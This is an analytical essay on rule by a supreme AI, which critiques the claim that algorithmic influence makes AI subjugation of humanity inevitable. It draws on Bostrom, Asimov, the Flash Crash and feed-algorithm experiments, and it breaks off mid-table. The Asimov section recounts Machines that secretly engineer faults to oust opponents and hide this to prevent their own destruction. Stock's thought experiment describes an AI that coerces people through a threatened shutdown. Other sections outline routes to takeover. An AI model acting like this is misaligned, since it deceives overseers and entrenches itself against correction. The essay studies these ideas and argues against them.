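# Rule by a Supreme Artificial Intelligence: The Existential Risk and the Claim That Subjugation Is Inevitable

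## What it would mean for an AI to govern humanity

A supreme AI is an artificial intelligence, or a united system of them, whose decisions on matters of consequence no human institution can overrule. No such system exists. Writers on existential risk discuss it as one way humanity could lose control of its future. Some people go further and make the inevitability claim, which is that AI will subjugate humanity whatever anyone now chooses to do. They reason that algorithms already steer so much of human life. "Supreme AI" is not a standard technical term. Writers cover the idea under several other terms, which readers need to understand before they can judge the inevitability claim.

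A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of machines, uses almost the same definition and examines whether the human legal order would remain sovereign alongside a superintelligence. The definition covers only ability, so an AI could meet it without having any power. For example, a superintelligence that answered questions inside a sealed laboratory would govern nobody. Even a mediocre program could govern a great deal if nobody could switch it off or reverse its rulings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI needs some channel to the world, such as a software tool or a person who acts on its output, and that cognitive ability does not by itself confer political power.

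An AI is aligned if its aims and conduct match what its designers or humanity intend. These intentions can differ, since a company or a government may intend things that most people would refuse. Alignment also leaves open who rules. People might give an aligned AI supreme power because they trusted it, and a badly misaligned AI might have no power because someone unplugged it in time. Corrigibility bears more directly on who rules. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) takes the term from earlier safety research, where it means that an AI cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, despite having incentives to resist. While an AI stays corrigible, the people entitled to correct it keep final authority, though this may depend more on the AI's conduct than on their own power.

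### Why a future in which everyone lives can be a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which people may survive. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans, a world where civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization is intact but permanently stuck in a form with little or no value. If rule by a supreme AI is a catastrophe that people survive, it will usually be an unrecoverable dystopia.

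Sienicki and Sienicki describe this outcome more precisely and call it permanent human disempowerment. People could remain numerous and prosperous while losing both their influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. Both losses have to occur, so dependence on machines, delegation, or a temporary loss of control is not enough by itself. Their notation separates a society's present condition from its prospects. *H*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at time *t*. *Q* is the probability that, given some hazardous process involving AI, people avoid losing that influence permanently. A country under an emergency government that will probably step down has a low *H* and a high *Q*. They propose no calibrated scale for *H* and no estimate of *Q*, so the symbols can help organize an argument but can't be used to make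 forecasts.

AI rule might be a catastrophe even if it kept people safe and well fed. One argument for this view is that any ruler will be wrong about some of what makes lives go well, and people with no say cannot correct the mistakes they notice. Another is that self-government is valuable in its own right. Rost finds this idea in the theory of subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them effectively. On this theory, a community may reasonably prefer to run its own affairs even where a higher authority would run them more efficiently.

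Neither argument will persuade someone who judges a future only by the happiness of the people in it and who trusts the AI to keep them happy. Even on that view, a comfortable future may not be good enough. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, considers a world where everyone lives as the most privileged citizens of today's richest nations do. A classical utilitarian might consider that world a dystopia if it were permanent, because people would never attain most of the value they could have. The entry also follows Ord in accepting that most inhabitants of a dystopia might want it. Whether a comfortable life under AI rule is a catastrophe therefore depends partly on a moral judgment about what that life lacks, which a survey of the governed could not replace.

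Loss of control is a related but broader term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "strict" loss of control only for permanent outcomes that affect all of humanity, notably extinction, and calls less absolute forms "bounded". An AI that copied itself across the internet and evaded its owners would be out of control in the bounded sense, but it might not govern anyone.

### Five relations between people and machines

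People who argue about whether algorithms "already rule" tend to conflate five relations: influence, dependence, delegated authority, final authority and domination. These relations differ in who can overrule whom, what they would have to give up to do so, and how long they will keep that ability.

| Relation | Who can overrule whom | At what cost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence:** a system affects what people see, believe, choose or obtain | Whoever receives the output can disregard it | Little, usually some time or convenience | At any moment |
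| **Dependence:** people need the system for something important | Users can still stop using it | High, because they lose a service or income that they cannot quickly replace | While substitutes survive, or people who can do the work |
| **Delegated authority:** an institution lets the system decide within a mandate | The person affected may have no power to refuse, but the institution can reverse the decision or withdraw the mandate | An appeal, a vote or a new law | While the institution can monitor the system and revoke its powers |
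| **Final authority:** the system's decisions stand | No human institution can overrule the system | No price that people are able to pay | While the condition lasts, which could be a week or for ever |
| **Domination:** a power can interfere in someone's choices at will | The person subject to the power cannot check whoever holds it, human or machine | The holder can interfere without answering for it | While the power exists, including years in which the holder leaves people alone |

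"Can" in this table means practical ability. A parliament may have the legal right to cancel an AI's decisions but be unable to tell which of them were wrong, or to keep the electricity on after cancelling them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that formal authority could persist in this way after effective influence had gone. Rost's test for any AI in government requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override the AI and have the abilities needed to use that power. People need to be able to set the aims that matter, contest decisions and change the arrangement, but they do not need to supervise every action or understand every component.

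The most important distinction is between delegated and final authority, because modern states delegate constantly. Central banks, constitutional courts and regulators all make binding decisions without being directly elected. According to Rost, this works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the body, assess its performance and take its powers back. An AI far more capable than its overseers could reverse this relation, because it would understand them much better than they understood it. Its superior knowledge would also not establish that it ought to rule, just as a doctor whose advice a patient always takes has no authority to command the patient. Rost calls the step from "you know better" to "you may command" the "expert/boss fallacy", a term borrowed from the political philosopher David Estlund.

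Domination can occur with or without the other relations. A landlord who can evict a tenant on a whim dominates the tenant without using a computer. A bank that uses an algorithm to reject applicants without giving reasons or allowing appeals may dominate them even if its regulator could shut the algorithm down. Republican political theorists, who developed the concept, hold that even a kind master dominates the people under him.

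### The singleton

The best-known term for undivided power over a whole world is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Bostrom groups such orders together because all of them can solve global coordination problems. For example, a singleton could end an arms race that every state regrets but is afraid to leave.

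The definition does not require an AI. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. Bostrom even includes a moral code whose followers favour one another until nobody benefits from staying outside. A singleton need not be cruel either, and one of Bostrom's examples is a friendly superintelligent machine. It could also contain many different independent agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not be a single machine. A superintelligent machine that was a singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

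Bostrom worries about what happens if a singleton turns out badly. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and a better-run neighbour can serve as a model for reform. A singleton has no rivals or neighbours, so none of these remedies would be available.

The concepts of a supreme AI and a singleton overlap but are not the same. A world republic run by humans would be a singleton with no supreme AI. Two rival AIs might each govern half the Earth, beyond the reach of any human institution, but neither would be a singleton, because each could threaten the other. Counting the machines does little to settle whether there is a singleton, because the count itself can depend on definitions. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if the machines communicated closely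 enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

### Four hard cases

If every driver in a city followed the same navigation app, its routes would determine which streets fill up and might affect traffic more than the city's planners do. Yet any driver could ignore the app and lose only a few minutes. No single driver could change the overall pattern of traffic, but the city could, by closing a road or regulating the company. The app's large-scale influence would become dependence if drivers forgot how to find their way and the city took down its signs, though even then the app would have no authority over anyone.

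A central bank is a harder case. Imagine that a model recommends the interest rate and that no official dares to depart from it, because officials will be blamed for the next recession if they override the model but not if they follow it. The law still gives them the decision, and the rate would change if they voted for a different one, so they keep final authority even though using it is personally risky. That authority becomes less secure the longer the arrangement lasts. After twenty years in which nobody has set a rate unaided, the bank may employ no one who could tell whether the model had gone wrong, and the legislature that supervises the bank may not be able to tell either. The officials would then have gradually gone from being reluctant to override the model to being unable to, without any change in the law.

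A statute could require judges to grant or refuse bail according to a computer's risk score. The score would then have harsh but delegated authority. It would look final to the defendant because the judge could not depart from it, but a legislature could repeal the statute, and a higher court might be able to strike it down. Defendants with no way to contest the score may well suffer domination, but the power over them would belong to the people who wrote the rule and can rewrite it. Whether an AI is supreme depends on everyone who could intervene, not only on the official closest to the decision, who often has the least power to do so.

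The fourth case is fictional. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place on a future Earth where war, unemployment and famine have ended. Four computers, the Machines, each direct the economy of one region, and a built-in law forbids them to harm people. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, but managers follow them because the results are better. Then Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small faults: a steel company has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain has fallen behind. Byerley traces several faults to members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent the Machines, and suspects them of ignoring instructions in order to discredit the system.

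The officials who run the regions disagree about what the Machines are. One admits that a regional chief has little to do because the Machine does all the work. Another calls it a labour-saving device that people could do without if they had to, and a third insists that it is only a tool. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, rejects all of this. She reasons that a Machine uses every act of disobedience as data, so it can estimate how far a given manager will stray and adjust its advice beforehand. The manager who disobeys then ends up doing what the Machine wanted. The faults are deliberate and just large enough to cost the Machines' opponents their positions, because the Machines have concluded that their own destruction would greatly harm humanity. When Byerley secretly asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation", and Calvin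 infers that people would be unhappy if they knew.

In Calvin's interpretation, everyone keeps the legal right to refuse the Machines, but no refusal changes the outcome. The Machines therefore hold final authority without an office or an army, and they use it for human good. They also meet Bostrom's two conditions for a singleton, although there are four of them and almost nobody knows that they rule. Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. Her answer is weaker than it sounds because the Machines, unlike a drought, study the people who resist them and arrange for those people to lose their jobs. People have often learned to manage forces that once ruled them, but the Machines would foresee any attempt to manage them.

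Calvin also concedes that the theory is a guess. Hidden rule would produce a late canal and a surplus of steel, but so would ordinary incompetence. Anyone who claims that machines already govern in secret has the same problem, because if they treat both obedience and disobedience as proof of control, no observation could count against their claim.

### The idea before modern AI

The idea was older than Asimov. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life and proposed that humans were creating their own successors. People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably live better for it, since machines would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler thought the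 machines' eventual supremacy was only "a question of time" and called for every one of them to be destroyed. He argued that anyone who called this impossible was proving that human servitude had already begun. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* that the letter later became the "Book of the Machines" in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

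In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. With *Erewhon* in mind, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In another remark that year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

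Good was more hopeful. In the 1962 essay, Good imagined machines that gave useful political and economic advice. He recommended that there should eventually be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built a machine, the two would presumably decide to join together, which Good called a possible route to world government. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gave the argument that later writers on superintelligence adopted. A machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

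Current accounts describe three routes to AI rule. In a takeover, AI systems gain control against the will of the humans who held it. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence through many separate acts of delegation, without any seizure of power. In a handover, humans deliberately transfer governing authority to AI systems they believe are aligned.

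## The argument that subjugation is inevitable because algorithms already steer us

People who make the inevitability claim seldom commit themselves to one of these routes. They start from the influence that algorithms already have and argue that it will keep growing until it amounts to rule. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Algorithms already shape what people see, what they choose and what institutions grant them.
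2. This influence grows as the systems become more capable and more people adopt them.
3. No step in its growth provokes refusal.
4. Influence that grows without refusal ends in rule.
5. Therefore AI will inevitably subjugate humanity.

Samuel Butler came close to asserting the whole argument in his 1863 letter to The Press, which describes people as becoming more subservient to machines "day by day". But he also called for the machines to be destroyed, which would have been pointless if their victory were certain whatever people did. Later writers mostly defend one or two of the premises without concluding that subjugation is inevitable.

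The first premise has the widest support. *Digital Normativity* (Fourneret and Yvert, 2020) describes three ways in which algorithms set standards that people come to accept as normal. First, an algorithm reproduces the most common patterns in its training data, good or bad. Second, a shopping site uses past purchases, without any information about customers' reasons, to predict what they will buy. Its suggestions then influence the purchases it learns from next. Third, when an algorithm predicts better than any expert, people may come to think it reasonable to rely on it alone, and efficiency becomes the standard for a good decision.

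El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) address the second premise in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, citing "Gabor's Law", the claim that people end up building whatever is technologically possible. They add that competition keeps AI companies going, since rivals would continue if one stopped. But they deny that expert forecasts show AI's path to be inevitable, because its development also depends on politics and regulation.

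Fourneret and Yvert give the most concrete example of the third premise. Belgian courts use algorithms to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice, and turns out to be wrong, may be accused of ignoring a more objective opinion. Judges keep the right to disagree, but the personal risk could become so great that none of them use it.

The fourth premise is similar to an argument by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by trial and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the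 human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. His argument does not rely on the influence of present algorithms, and he thinks that succession could turn out well.

### The Flash Crash and humans as "artifacts"

In *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, Demetis and Lee (2018) argue that people and technology have exchanged roles, so that people are now artifacts, or tools, which technology shapes and uses. They draw on systems theory, particularly the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this theory, a system has properties that none of its parts has alone, it responds to its own output, and everything outside it is its environment. Demetis and Lee reason that as technology takes over more decisions, people move out of the system that makes those decisions and into its environment, where they supply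 inputs and react to the results.

Demetis and Lee argue that designers control a program only while it runs in isolation. Once programs react to one another, the joint result can be something that nobody chose. This is their answer to the obvious objection that people write the algorithms, so an algorithm's decisions are indirectly its designers' decisions. For instance, two sellers on Amazon used programs that each set the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, based on the other's price. When someone intervened ten days later, the price had reached $23,698,655.93. Sellers also cannot easily stop using such programs, because their competitors will keep using them.

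Their main example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Investors were already worried that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, had fallen 2.5 percent. At about 2:32 a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned. E-mini contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The trader could have managed the sale personally but, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, chose an algorithm that fed in orders at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

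At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in thousandths of a second, absorbed these sales. Then their programs began to sell aggressively too. This raised trading volume, and because the fund's algorithm set its pace by volume, it sold even faster. The Dow fell 998.5 points. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some trades went through at a penny or less and others at $100,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices then steadied. Broad indexes regained almost all of their sudden loss within 90 seconds.

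The crash does show that people can lose control of an important process for minutes at a time. A person needs about 215 milliseconds to click a button, while traders had invested in an 825-mile cable between Chicago and New York to save three milliseconds. Demetis and Lee also emphasise that every algorithm worked as its designers had specified, and that the spiral came from their interaction. The official findings, which Drum (2010) quotes in a column for *Mother Jones*, traced the plunge to a single firm's attempt to hedge its position, so Demetis and Lee go too far when they conclude that the crash had no identifiable cause in the ordinary sense. That firm's order started the fall, and the interaction of many programs made it so steep.

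The evidence that technology had taken over from people is weaker. Demetis and Lee point out that only another algorithm, the automatic pause, was fast enough to stop the trading algorithms. But the exchange's staff had decided beforehand that trading should stop if prices moved too far. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), the pause allowed market participants to enter, change or cancel orders, and the recovery followed. Exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Within weeks the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. People had given the algorithms authority over individual trades, and human institutions could reverse those trades and change what the algorithms were allowed to do. The crash is also a poor example of technology "using" people, because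 it served no human or machine purpose.

The theoretical half of the argument has a separate weakness. In Luhmann's theory, society consists of communications, and human minds are always outside it, in its environment. People would therefore be "outside" even a stock exchange that used no computers. Since the theory puts people outside every social institution, their position there cannot be a sign that machines have subjugated them.

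Demetis and Lee do not claim that the process is irreversible, and they decline to judge whether algorithmic trading is good or bad. Demetis was more openly worried in *Algorithms have already taken over human decision making*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, where he warned that people were setting themselves up for "technological domination". But he advised deciding what this means "while we still can".

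### Serving machines that have given no orders

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock gives a different reason to think that subjugation has begun. He imagines a moderately clever AI that wants humans to serve it without realizing. It would have them generate more electricity, manufacture advanced chips, mine rare earths and build more memory. It would also have them carry phones everywhere, record their conversations and put their weapons under its control. Stock says people are already doing all of this, and some of the cleverest neglect their families to do it. In his view, an AI would have no reason to enslave or exterminate such useful servants.

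The behaviour this comparison describes has a simpler explanation. People build data centres because customers pay for what the machines produce, and governments compete to have them for the same reason. A dairy farmer gets up at five every morning to feed and milk the cows, but this does not put the cows in charge. Who rules depends on who could stop the arrangement. The companies could stop building data centres, though at great cost, and the machines could not make them continue.

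The work that Stock lists also gives people power, because a machine that needs them to mine its metals and run its power stations is vulnerable if they refuse. Butler expected this dependence to last until machines could reproduce by themselves. People would lose some of this power if robots took over the mines, factories and power stations.

Stock also describes how a hostile superintelligence could dispose of humanity with little effort. It would wait a hundred years while people put AI in charge of transport, commerce, factories and electricity, then switch itself off everywhere at once. Such an AI might only need to threaten a shutdown, since people who could not survive without it would have a strong reason to obey. Dependence could plausibly give an AI authority in this way, but only if human decisions over another century removed every alternative. Stock offers this as a thought experiment,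 and Live Science, which published the extract, notes that Stock does not personally believe in such doomsday scenarios.

### Voluntary servitude

Defenders of the third premise have to explain why people would keep accepting a power that was gradually subjugating them. Several writers take their explanation from Étienne de La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, a French essay printed in 1576. La Boétie asked why a million people obey one tyrant who is no stronger than any of them. He argued that the tyrant has only the power they give him, since they supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them.

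The essay explains obedience mainly by custom. The first generation submits because someone forces it to, but its children have never known anything else and obey without regret. Pleasure also keeps people obedient. After Cyrus of Persia captured Sardis, the capital of Lydia, its people rebelled. Cyrus did not want to sack so fine a city or keep an army there, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games, and never had to use force against the Lydians again. La Boétie wrote that a pyramid of people who profit from their access to the ruler also supports tyranny.

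Fourneret and Yvert apply the point about custom to digital norms. They suggest that people who remember life before algorithms may stay vigilant, but later generations may not notice that they have lost anything. The change would come through small alterations in everyday practice, so no one would have to use force. *La servitù volontaria nella società algoritmica*, a paper in Italian, develops a related hypothesis that algorithmic technologies are a "misfortune" that brings about new forms of servitude. *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026), an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, also treats AI as a source of deference and passivity.

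It is debatable whether La Boétie's phrase "voluntary servitude" fits. Fourneret (2016), in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, examined how critics of social media use it. Two of these critics, Serge Proulx and Mary Jane Kwok Choon, pointed to two features of Facebook. One broadcast every change in a user's profile to their contacts, and the other, Beacon, collected purchase records for advertising. According to them, most people knowingly accepted this. Fourneret found some of the structure La Boétie described, but also limits to the comparison.

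One limit is that using Facebook is far less of a burden for most people than living under a tyrant, so their acceptance needs less explaining. They may think the exchange worthwhile. A larger difficulty is that La Boétie was trying to show that servitude can end. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he tells the tyrant's subjects. They need not attack the tyrant, because he will fall once they stop supporting him. The modern writers who borrow the idea also propose remedies. Fourneret and Yvert want philosophers to work alongside engineers from the start of a design, and schools to prepare the generations born with AI. *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* calls for active resistance.

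La Boétie may have been too optimistic. A person who alone refuses to serve can expect punishment, and La Boétie admits that lovers of liberty remain ineffective under a tyrant because they do not know one another. An AI that controlled enough robots could ignore even a general strike, because it would not need human eyes and hands. But its subjects' servitude would then no longer be voluntary in La Boétie's sense. His theory explains why people might fail to use a power they still have, but it gives no reason to think they are bound to lose that power.

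### From small steps to final authority

The move from the third premise to the fourth resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites. If taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, someone could remove the grains one by one and still have a heap when a single grain was left. The inevitability argument has the same form: no single extension of algorithmic influence is worth refusing, so people will never refuse, however many extensions there are.

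The conclusion does not follow, because people can respond to the total influence that algorithms have as well as to each small increase. If there is a limit to the total they will tolerate, they will resist the step that exceeds it, even if that step is no larger than the hundred before it. Similarly, a drinker can decide to stop after a glass no bigger than the others. People's acceptance of past steps therefore cannot establish the third premise, which also covers every future step.

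Someone who accepts La Boétie's account of custom can answer that *T* also rises, since people get used to what they have. If tolerance always grew at least as fast as influence, people would never refuse. Or they might refuse too late, after losing the skills or legal powers they needed to act on their refusal. Both are possible, but they are predictions about how fast things change, and the small size of each step is not evidence for either. The puzzle doesn't support optimism either, since a thousand apps together might make a society unfree even if no single app does.

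The argument's second gap is between influence and final authority. People in modern countries schedule almost every working hour by the clock, and the influence of clocks on daily life grew for centuries with hardly any resistance. Yet a parliament can move every clock in the country by an hour, and many do so twice a year. Influence can grow very large without changing who can overrule whom. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that growing influence destroys people's ability to reverse it. AI might do that in ways that clocks could not, such as by resisting correction or replacing everyone who understood the work. But proponents have to show that such a mechanism exists, and growing influence alone is not enough to establish it.

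The argument also leaves open who the ruler would be. *Digital Domination* (2025), a defence of the republican idea of liberty, attributes the unaccountable power that AI creates both to algorithms and to the corporations that develop them. The corporations' share is much easier to demonstrate at present. Facebook's software selected what users saw, but the company could rewrite that software and kept the advertising revenue. The company may well have dominated its users, but they were subject to other people with powerful tools, as are defendants whose bail depends on a risk score. La Boétie's pyramid describes that situation better than Butler's mechanical kingdom.

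Domination by a company that uses AI and domination by an AI itself call for different remedies. Competition law, public ownership or a right of appeal might free people from a domineering company, but none of them would restrain an AI that its own makers could not control. A company could also gather power through its AI and then lose control of it, but evidence that the company had gathered power would not be evidence that it had lost control of the AI.

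### Four senses of "inevitable"

Strictly speaking, something is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone does, as the sun will eventually burn out. The claim is that subjugation is inevitable in this sense, but the argument could not prove it even if all four premises were true. The third premise, that people do not refuse, describes their choices and does not establish what would happen if they did refuse. Similarly, a smoker who never tries to quit will go on smoking, but this does not mean that trying would have failed.

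"Inevitable" can also mean certain to happen if someone builds a superintelligence. Sutton's last step has this form, since it predicts where power will go once machines are more intelligent than people. So does the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the book is about extinction rather than rule. A person could accept such a claim and campaign against building the machine for that reason. Whether someone will build it anyway is a separate question.

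People often call a development inevitable because no single actor can prevent it. An Amazon seller cannot end algorithmic pricing by giving it up, and an AI company that stopped its research might only lose its place to a rival. Sutton's first step, that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, describes the same problem. But the actors together, or an authority that can bind them all, may be able to prevent what none of them could prevent alone. No trading firm could have slowed the market by itself in 2010, but the exchanges and regulators could impose a pause on everyone.

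Finally, many speakers use "inevitable" loosely to mean "very likely". That can be a reasonable opinion, and it is the only one of the four senses that doesn't require certainty. A speaker who uses the word this way should say how likely the outcome is, and over what period.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose that someone is 90 percent confident of each premise. Each figure is conditional on the premises before it, so that 0.9 is the probability of the second premise if the first is true, of the third if the first two are true, and so on. The probability that all four are true is then the product:

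0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Four premises that each seem nearly certain, at 90 percent, therefore give a conclusion with a probability of about 0.66. Sutton said his own four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen", but at 90 percent each they would give the same result. For the product to reach 95 percent, each premise would need a probability of about 0.987. If the first premise is taken as certain, the other three would each need about 0.983. If the third premise is given a probability of 0.5 and the rest stay at 0.9, the product is about 0.36.

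Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction. A sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the story into enough stages, since ten stages at 0.9 come to only 0.35. People also tend to set the probabilities of later stages too low because they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened. The figure of 0.66 is the probability that all the premises in this set are true. AI could come to rule in some other way even if one of them were false, so 0.66 is a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, not an estimate of it.

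The probability of AI rule is higher if several routes lead to it. Suppose that takeover, gradual disempowerment and handover each had a probability of 0.4 and were independent of one another. The probability of escaping all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, which leaves a 0.78 chance that at least one would happen. AI rule would then be more likely than not, even though no single route would be. This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the same conditions produced either all three or none, for example because each depended on whether governments cooperated, the probability of AI rule would be only 0.4.

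Time has a similar effect. If the risk of disaster is a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.98 to the hundredth power, or about 13 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 87 percent. Over a thousand years it is practically 100 percent. Butler's remark that machine supremacy was only a question of time is correct if the yearly risk never falls. But if the risk starts at 2 percent and halves every year, the chance of disaster over all future time is only about 4 percent. If the risk halves every ten years, the chance is about 26 percent.

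An event with some risk of happening each year is certain to happen eventually only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. A constant risk meets this condition, however small it is, but a risk that keeps halving does not. These examples are not estimates of the actual danger, but they show that someone who says AI rule must eventually come is predicting that people will never learn to reduce the risk quickly enough.

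## What is known about the influence algorithms have now

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that algorithms already shape what people see, what they choose and what institutions grant them. It is the only one of the four premises that concerns just the present, so researchers can test it. Several teams have done so with social media feeds and chatbots by changing what an algorithm shows to a randomly chosen group of people, then comparing that group with people whose algorithm stayed the same. The evidence about institutions comes mostly from courts and public inquiries, because governments do not randomly assign decisions such as welfare debts.

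### Social media feeds

A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. A chronological feed, the older alternative, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, and they published the results in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report that the switch reduced engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, report that changing how much users saw from sources on their own political side also made no detectable difference.

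Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these changes had been too broad, and that feeds polarize people mainly by showing them particular kinds of post. They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four. The team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. After a three-day baseline, a browser extension moved polarizing posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others' for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

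Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer polarizing posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The team calculated that Americans' feelings toward the other party had taken about three years to cool by that much. But the data are also compatible with effects close to zero or about twice as large. Participants also felt angrier or less angry while they scrolled, but this had faded by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer. *Science* published the study in 2025, and Northeastern Global News gives the published effect as two degrees in each direction.

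Gauthier and colleagues noticed a different gap in the Meta research. That research tested only what happened when an algorithm was switched off for people who already used it, not what happened when people first started using one. In 2023 X let its users choose either kind of feed, so the team could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. They recruited active American users, 76 percent of whom were on the algorithmic feed, the default. They then paid each participant to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

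Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2 percent of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithm were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between people. Party allegiance and hostility toward the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

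The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists, and it favoured conservative content. People who tried it began to follow conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. This could also be why the Meta experiment found no effect.

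Some of the asymmetry may exist because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger wish for control, and reacted differently to the same posts. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results apply to X in 2023, and the company can change its algorithm at any time.

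How long the effect lasts matters more to the inevitability argument than its size. If an algorithm changes whom people listen to, its influence can continue after it is switched off, and their opinions may not return to where they were. Still, any participant could have unfollowed an activist with one click. The company chose what to promote, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Piccardi's team could rearrange the same feed without the company's help.

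### Chatbots that argue

A feed mostly selects words that other people have written, whereas a chatbot can write its own and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

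The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The table gives each human group's average effect compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
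|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
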